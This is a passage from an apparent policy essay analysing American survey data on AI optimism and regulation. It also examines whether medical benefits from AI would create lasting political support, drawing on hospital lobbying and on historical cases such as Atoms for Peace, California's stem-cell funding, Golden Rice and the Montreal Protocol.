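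| Very positive | 43% |

The strongest optimists were more satisfied with existing rules than other people were, but hardly any wanted fewer. Fifty-three percent of them said the government had done about the right amount, which leaves only about 4 percent for "too much". Many of them should have chosen "too much" if people opposed regulation because they expected great benefits.

That result is only suggestive. Just 7 percent of the sample, about 93 people, expected a very positive effect, and a figure for such a small group could easily be off by ten points. Existing federal rules were also light, so someone who thought them about right might still oppose a strict new law on frontier models.

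The gap between pessimists and optimists doesn't show that optimism reduces support for rules. Fifty-three percent of Republicans said the government had done too little, compared with 77 percent of Democrats. If Republicans were also more optimistic, party loyalty could explain part of the gap between optimists and pessimists.

### Frequent users and experts

Navigator found that even AI's heaviest users and biggest fans overwhelmingly wanted more regulation. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey gives more detail about daily users, but the institute had called in 2023 for a pause in AI development, so it had an interest in the result.

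In that survey, Bryson Gillette asked about several ways to govern advanced AI. The three most popular among daily users were regulating it like software, regulating it like pharmaceuticals, and allowing development under heavy regulation. But 39 percent of daily users also supported unrestricted development, which made them one of the groups most open to it. Respondents could support more than one approach, and some must have supported contradictory ones. Frequent users therefore seem more tolerant of fast development, but not strongly opposed to rules.

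People who already like AI are more likely to use it every day, and many of them work in technology, so using AI may not cause this tolerance. Among survey respondents who would let companies develop expert-level AI under normal business conditions or as fast as possible, 20 percent worked in technology and 64 percent were men.

In the survey, 83 percent of respondents saw cures as a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while between 59 and 64 percent saw each of six listed risks as a good reason not to. The risks included mass unemployment and systems that pursue their goals in harmful ways. At least 47 percent of respondents must have accepted both cures as a reason for development and the latter risk as a reason against it.

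People who knew more about AI were more likely to accept arguments both for and against developing it. Among those who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do, 91 percent thought cures were a good reason for development and 72 percent thought harmful goals were a good reason against it. Among those who scored lowest, the figures were 68 and 56 percent. Better information may make people more aware of both the medical benefits and the dangers.

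AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) draws on surveys from 2024. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56 percent of the experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. Yet both groups worried that the government would regulate AI too little. The experts presumably knew more than most people about AI's benefits but still did not oppose regulation.

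### Approval of medical uses

In the Annenberg survey, opinion of AI depended heavily on what it was for.

| Area | Expect a positive effect |
|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% |
| Government effectiveness | 24% |
| Creative arts | 22% |
| The economy | 19% |
| Mental health and well-being | 17% |
| Household utility costs | 14% |
| Relations between the United States and China | 5% |

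Since 57 percent expected AI to help medical research and only 17 percent expected it to help the country overall, at least 40 percent expected medical progress without an overall benefit. These people already accept that AI will help medicine, so repeating the promise of cures is unlikely to change their minds about AI unless they come to think cures matter more than the harms they expect.

The public approves of AI less in medical care than in medical research. In Quinnipiac's March poll, respondents were split on whether AI would do more good or harm in health care. Even when told that AI might read scans better than humans, 81 percent wanted a combination of human and AI judgement. Hospitals could satisfy that preference at any speed of frontier development.

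Poll questions about "AI" probably don't make people think of medicine. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked people which type of AI they thought of first, 29 percent named chatbots and 1 percent named anything medical. About six in ten chatbot users said chatbots made them more productive. Such visible benefits have spread widely since 2023, but no AI-designed drug has yet reached American pharmacies. Polls have therefore tested how the public responds to convenient software, but not yet how it would respond to a cure.

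CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a September 2026 poll in which most Americans expected AI to lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs but still wanted its development to slow down. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop AI completely. Medical hopes may explain why people reject a permanent ban. CBS used YouGov's online panel, so the result is less reliable than one from a random sample.

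### Trust in those who promise benefits

People may also discount a promise because of who makes it. In a May poll by CBS News, large majorities thought AI companies were promoting AI to gain power and replace workers. Smaller majorities saw medical and scientific advances as a motive. In September, Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

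*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* used a panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025 to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents rated scientists on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. They viewed AI scientists most negatively overall, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences.

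The argument from benefits would be more persuasive if people mainly doubted that AI research was useful, because a successful drug would directly address that doubt. But someone who thinks researchers are careless could accept that the drug works and still want them to slow down.

### Opinion in other countries

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked about it. In South Korea, 16 percent of people were more concerned than excited in 2025, compared with half of Americans.

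South Korea has regulated AI even though its public is comparatively relaxed about the technology. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, supports the industry but also imposes duties on developers of the largest models and regulates high-impact uses, including some in medicine. The law doesn't show how much regulation the public wanted, and South Koreans might have accepted less.

### Jobs, data centres and party politics

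The American trend can't show how visible benefits affected opinion, because several other things changed at the same time. In simplified form:

change in opinion = effect of benefits + effect of job fears + effect of data centres + effect of safety incidents + everything else

A poll measures only the combined effect of everything that influences opinion. If good experiences with AI reduced concern by ten points and fears about jobs increased it by ten, Pew would have found no change, just as if neither had any effect. Concern might have risen much further without the benefits.

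Fears about jobs grew. McClain and Park found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. When Quinnipiac asked about job opportunities, the share expecting a decrease rose from 56 to 70 percent in one year. Data centres had also become a local issue. In the Annenberg survey, 49 percent opposed building one in their area and 21 percent supported it.

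Party politics also affected opinion. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in 2021 and 2023, but that the two parties were level by 2025. According to Roser's figures, Democrats were 7 points more concerned by June 2026. Concern in the whole population was the same in 2023 and 2026, so Republicans must have become less worried and Democrats more. Both groups had seen the same new uses of AI, so the shift more likely happened because a Republican president had begun to champion the industry.

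Two Quinnipiac polls, one before and one after the July 2026 attack by AI agents, don't show clearly whether the attack changed public opinion. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55 percent before it and 53 percent after it, a difference well within the margin of error. But an attack on another company's computers could have made people more afraid of future AI without changing their answer about daily life. Good news during those months could also have offset the attack's effect.

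Surveys that followed the same people for several years would help more. Researchers could compare people who began using AI, or whose relatives received a treatment developed with it, with similar people who had neither experience. They would still have to allow for differences between the groups, because they cannot randomly assign people to live with AI for several years.

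## How beneficial uses could create lasting political support

AI's benefits could affect politics without making AI popular. Once hospitals, laboratories or armed forces depend on a model, a law restricting it could hurt them, and a hospital association can influence a bill that few voters have heard of.

### Policy feedback

Policy feedback occurs when a policy changes the politics that follow it. In its most familiar form, people and organisations that gain from a policy campaign to keep it. The political scientist Paul Pierson set out two mechanisms in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). A policy gives people resources and incentives to defend it, as well as information that shapes how they see their interests.

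Pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War show how a policy can create both defenders and opponents. As the pensions became more generous, more veterans joined their main organisation, the Grand Army of the Republic, which then set up a committee in Washington to lobby for pensions. But politicians also used the pensions to reward supporters, and disgust at this weakened the case for giving pensions to all old people.

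Most hospitals buy AI from companies instead of getting it through a government programme, but private arrangements can also create lasting political support. For example, many Americans get health insurance through an employer, and their reluctance to lose it has constrained attempts to reform the health system.

### From adopting a model to defending it

For AI, the process would have four steps.

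1. A hospital adopts a tool that drafts doctors' notes with a general-purpose model.
2. It comes to rely on the tool. It trains staff, connects the tool to patient records and books more appointments in the time saved.
3. A proposed law threatens the tool or the company that supplies the model.
4. The hospital asks its trade association to oppose the law.

The fourth step depends on what the law would take away. Suppose the hospital has 500 doctors and the tool saves each of them half an hour a day, or 250 hours in all. Next year's model would save each doctor six more minutes a day, or another 50 hours.

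| Proposed law | What happens to the hospital | Time lost each working day |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the present model | Doctors write their own notes again | 250 hours |
| One-year pause in training new models | It keeps the tool but gets the better one a year late | 50 hours, for a year |
| Safety report before each release | It keeps the tool but may get the better one some weeks late | 50 hours, for some weeks |

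Relying on AI gives an organisation a reason to defend access to existing models, but not necessarily to demand faster development of new ones. A hospital that uses an AI tool, for example, has a strong reason to fight a ban on it but a much weaker one to fight a pause in developing new models. Its doctors know what the current tool does for them, but can only predict what the next one would do.

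Rapid development can even inconvenience a hospital, which may have to retest a tool whenever the supplier changes the model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users protested to keep the old model, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

A research group has more reason to want new models if current ones can't solve its problem. A defence agency may have the most reason, because last year's model may not be good enough once an adversary has a better one. Customers who rely on existing models could also come to support faster development if their supplier convinced them that it needed revenue from new models to survive. They might then oppose a pause for fear of losing the tools they already had.

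### What health organisations asked for

In December 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services asked how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. The Federation of American Hospitals (2026), which represents more than 1,000 tax-paying hospitals and health systems, replied that differing state rules were the biggest barrier to responsible adoption. It asked for one federal framework for AI in health care that would override state laws. It also wanted better payment for using AI and opposed letting individual patients opt out of tools built into hospital systems. In March it repeated its request for a single national standard to a Senate committee.

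This is good evidence for the first part of the process. Hospitals have adopted AI and are lobbying for laws that make it easier to use. But the federation's main requests did not include faster frontier development. It complained that hospitals didn't know how updating a model would affect the model's legal status, a problem that more frequent updates could make worse. It also wanted developers to be held responsible for harm caused by flaws in their tools.

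The American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* (2026) made similar requests on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations. The association wanted Congress to override state privacy laws, partly because they restrict the data available to AI tools. It also asked HHS to withdraw a proposed cybersecurity rule that would have required hospitals to restore their systems within 72 hours of an attack. Yet it wanted AI vendors that hold patient data to meet the same privacy and security standards as hospitals.

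The association was also concerned about payment. It calculated that Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, paid hospitals only 83 cents for each dollar they spent on Medicare patients in 2023. It wanted more money for AI, but not at the expense of other services. A hospital that can't afford existing AI tools has more to gain from such funding than from a newer model.

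The hospitals wrote about adoption, but that was what the government had asked about. Their replies suggest that hospitals can lobby hard for AI without taking up frontier developers' priorities, though they don't show what the hospitals would do if Congress were about to pass a pause.

The hospitals and frontier developers can have different priorities even when both want pre-emption. The hospitals want relief from state rules on using AI, but the June 2026 draft in Congress would have left those rules in place. Broadband Breakfast reported that the draft would also have made large frontier developers hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A hospital group could support uniform rules for hospitals and still accept strict audits for developers.

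### Doctors, insurers and patients

Organisations that use AI also disagree with one another. Insurers use it to decide which treatments to pay for, and hospitals and doctors complain that this leads to wrongful refusals. The American Hospital Association wants a qualified clinician to review every AI recommendation to deny care. AHIP, which represents insurers, has called for a "consistent, national approach", according to PYMNTS, and warned that a patchwork of state mandates could divert resources from patients. Hospitals and insurers might jointly oppose differing state laws, but they would probably fight over the national rules that replaced them.

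Doctors' organisations have asked for further limits. Pierce, in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, reports that the American Medical Association opposes replacing doctors' review with autonomous AI and wants regulations requiring doctors to lead any use of AI in health care. According to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026), the association has also pressed Congress to require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, limit advertising, and require review by the Food and Drug Administration when a chatbot in effect provides clinical care. These rules might protect patients, but they would also protect doctors from competition.

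A trial in Utah shows how the people who lose from AI may organise sooner than those who gain. A company called Doctronic uses AI to help renew prescriptions, which could help patients who struggle to see a doctor. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner authorises every request. In April 2026, the state's Medical Licensing Board nevertheless recommended suspending the programme, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). The board argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment.

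Tanner also reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 bills affecting AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law by the end of July. So the spread of AI through medicine has given legislators more to regulate, as well as creating users who defend it.

Patient groups might be the most persuasive opponents of a slowdown, since their members would be harmed by delayed treatments. The National Health Council (2025), whose core members are patient organisations, sent a statement to a House committee for a September hearing on AI in health care. The council supported a bill meant to get insurers to cover new technologies promptly. It also asked for continuous oversight, less biased tools and a role for patients in making policy. It did not ask Congress to speed up frontier development or override state AI laws.

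This is more striking because the council's members include drug and device companies, which might be expected to favour speed. The National Health Council's *Policy & Advocacy Leadership (2024–2025)* lists Amazon, the consultancy Deloitte and the drug companies Sanofi and Amgen as participants in the group that produced the council's principles for health AI. It does not list them as donors, so it shows that companies had access to the council's work but not that they paid for its positions.

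The Alliance for the Future, an AI advocacy group, did ask for pre-emption on patients' behalf at the same hearing. Writing for the group in *AI and the Future of American Health Care*, Metzger (2025) said that a patchwork of state AI laws would keep "patients in limbo when they could be on the path to recovery." His examples were systems that find colon polyps or predict who will survive a rare cancer. These specialised tools are already in use, so his statement is better evidence for adopting them widely than for developing frontier models faster.

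There is little direct evidence that beneficiaries defend frontier developers. Nearly all of it comes from health care, and it can't be extended to universities or security agencies. A security agency can advise a president in private, so it could have a great deal of influence without writing a public letter.

### Promises before results

Policy feedback depends on benefits that people already have. The sociology of expectations studies how promises affect a technology before it has benefited anyone. Sociologists in this field treat promises as changing behaviour whether or not they come true.

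The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how a promise can become a requirement. Researchers say a technology could cure a disease, and funders give them money to try. Companies invest because they fear being left behind, and officials remove legal obstacles so that their country can compete. By then, many people have planned around the promise and expect someone to fulfil it. Sam Altman's suggestion that ten gigawatts of computing power might help cure cancer could work the same way by attracting money and planning permission for data centres years before anyone knows whether he was right.

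The people closest to the research are often less confident than the investors and officials who rely on it, because they see the failed experiments. News coverage can narrow or widen this gap in confidence. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American newspapers, found that their AI coverage was generally cautious and focused on current uses rather than speculative futures. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The study measured what the newspapers printed, so it can't show whether readers or legislators believed it.

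When a promise fails, supporters may lose their funding. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI research had fallen far short of its early claims, and the government cut support for most of it. But supporters can also postpone the date, promise a different benefit, or blame a regulator for the delay. Blaming a regulator turns the failed promise into a new argument against regulation, and the blame is sometimes justified.

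### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that nuclear technology could serve medicine and farming and bring electricity to parts of the world that lacked it. His Atoms for Peace programme supported sharing nuclear technology with other countries. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors, and in 1957 it capped their liability for accidents.

The promise of peaceful atomic energy also had a military use. Stefan Possony, a consultant to the Defense Department, had advised that people would accept the atomic bomb more readily if atomic energy also served constructive purposes. The American stockpile grew from roughly 1,000 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960, so the peaceful programme didn't prevent the military one from expanding. It is much harder to establish whether it made the public more willing to accept the weapons.

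Nuclear technology provided medical treatments and, eventually, about a fifth of American electricity, though the electricity was never as cheap as some officials had predicted. In the mid-1970s, most Americans still favoured building more plants. Support fell after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and by the mid-1980s most people opposed new plants.

The law was more durable than public opinion. Congress has repeatedly renewed the cap on liability, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years. Utilities kept most of their existing reactors running, but after 1978 they ordered no new ones for about 30 years. High costs were a major reason. The industry had enough political support to keep the liability cap and its existing reactors, but not enough to keep growing.

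### California's stem-cell measure

In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Supporters took the issue to California's voters in 2004 with Proposition 71. Their campaign prominently featured patients and their families, and offered hope of treatments for diabetes, Parkinson's disease and spinal injuries. The measure passed with 59 percent of the vote. It authorised $3 billion in state borrowing and wrote a right to conduct stem-cell research into the state constitution.

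By 2020 the state agency had helped pay for laboratories and more than 60 clinical trials. One treatment it supported gave working immune systems to dozens of children born without them. The treatment used the children's own blood stem cells rather than embryonic ones. But the agency had not produced a widely used treatment for diabetes, Parkinson's disease or paralysis.

When the money was running out, supporters asked voters for another $5.5 billion, and voters agreed by 51 percent to 49. The narrower margin may partly reflect disappointment, though the second vote also took place during a pandemic and after federal restrictions had been relaxed.

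Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of policy feedback. The 2004 measure reserved 10 of the 29 seats on the agency's board for patient advocates, and gave others to universities and research institutes that could apply for its grants. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended a more independent board because of these conflicts of interest. Patient organisations and the University of California's governing board then supported the 2020 measure. They were defending a source of money and treatments, and had little need to persuade the public that the original promises had been kept.

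### Golden Rice

In 2000, researchers in Switzerland and Germany announced a genetically modified rice containing beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Time magazine said on its cover that the rice could save a million children a year. The biotechnology industry used the rice to advertise genetically modified crops in general, although most of those on sale at the time helped farmers control weeds and insects.

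Supporters of Golden Rice argued that delaying it led to preventable deaths, much as Andreessen later argued about AI. In 2014, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because of the delay. Two years later, more than 100 Nobel laureates urged Greenpeace to end its opposition and asked how many poor people must die before the world considered it a "crime against humanity".

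Opposition and strict approval rules slowed the project. But the first version also contained too little beta-carotene, and breeders then struggled to put the trait into local varieties without reducing the harvest. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover therefore disputed that activists were the main cause of the delay. By then, vitamin supplements and fortified food were also reducing the deficiency in some places, so the rice could save fewer children than it could have in 2000.

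The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024. The promise did not win European acceptance of genetically modified food either, and the European Union introduced stricter labelling rules in 2003.

Genetically modified soybeans were a less inspiring crop than Golden Rice, but they had more effect on the law in Brazil. Farmers in the south planted smuggled seeds while the crop was still illegal, because it made weeds easier to control. In 2003 the government let them sell the harvest, and a 2005 law established a process for approving genetically modified crops. These farmers would have lost a harvest if the ban had been enforced, whereas few farmers had ever grown Golden Rice.

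### Differences from AI

All three programmes needed government permission or money before they could deliver much. AI companies mostly use private money and can usually release a model without a licence, so they can gain users first and argue about regulation afterwards. In some respects, this makes the Brazilian soybeans a better guide to AI than Golden Rice.

AI also has far more users than any of these technologies had when the arguments about them began. But a user can often switch models in days, whereas an electricity company can't easily replace a reactor. A hospital might do little to help a particular supplier if a competitor's model works as well. AI also changes so quickly that today's users may never have used the model that opponents most want to restrict, and so may not defend it.

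These three cases suggest that winning support with a promise is different from keeping that support once people have benefited, but they are too few to establish how often promises succeed.

### Exemptions that make limits easier to accept

Visible benefits could also help regulation pass. If legislators protect the medical uses that people value, hospitals and patients have less reason to join frontier developers in opposing a bill.

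Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, countries phased out chemicals called CFCs but could allow temporary exemptions for essential uses, including asthma inhalers. Patients could keep their medicine while manufacturers replaced CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. Drug companies eventually developed inhalers without CFCs, and the United States ended the exemption for the most common type in 2008. Many American patients then paid more because the new inhalers had no generic versions.

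The promise of nuclear energy also made limits on nuclear weapons easier to accept. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the treaty confirmed their right to peaceful nuclear energy. However, this also left more countries with knowledge and materials that could help them build a bomb.

Some proposals to limit AI development already distinguish it from the uses of AI that people value. In October 2025, a group of public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The preamble to their statement acknowledged that AI tools may bring health and prosperity, according to CBS News. People could therefore support the ban and still value medical AI.

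Bill Cassidy, the physician who chairs the Senate health committee, has drafted a bill on medical AI called the PATIENT AI Act. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026), it would let the Food and Drug Administration review software changes on a rolling basis and create a way to pay for AI tools. These provisions address two of the hospitals' main complaints without loosening any rule on frontier models. If Congress passed them, hospitals might have less reason to oppose a separate law on frontier development. Granting European device makers' requests to change the rules on their own products could have a similar effect.

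Exempting a use is much easier than exempting the development of a general-purpose model. A regulator could measure the CFCs in an inhaler and keep them out of refrigerators, but a company can't train only the medical part of a frontier model. If a pause exempted any model intended for medical research, every frontier developer could claim the exemption, and the pause would limit almost nothing.

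Legislators could instead protect specialised systems and models already on the market, and give approved researchers early access to a new model while its public release was on hold, much as Anthropic did for software defenders. Specialised systems and existing models could still be protected during a pause in training, but there would be no new model to give researchers early access to. Patients waiting for a discovery that required the next model would still have a reason to object to the pause.
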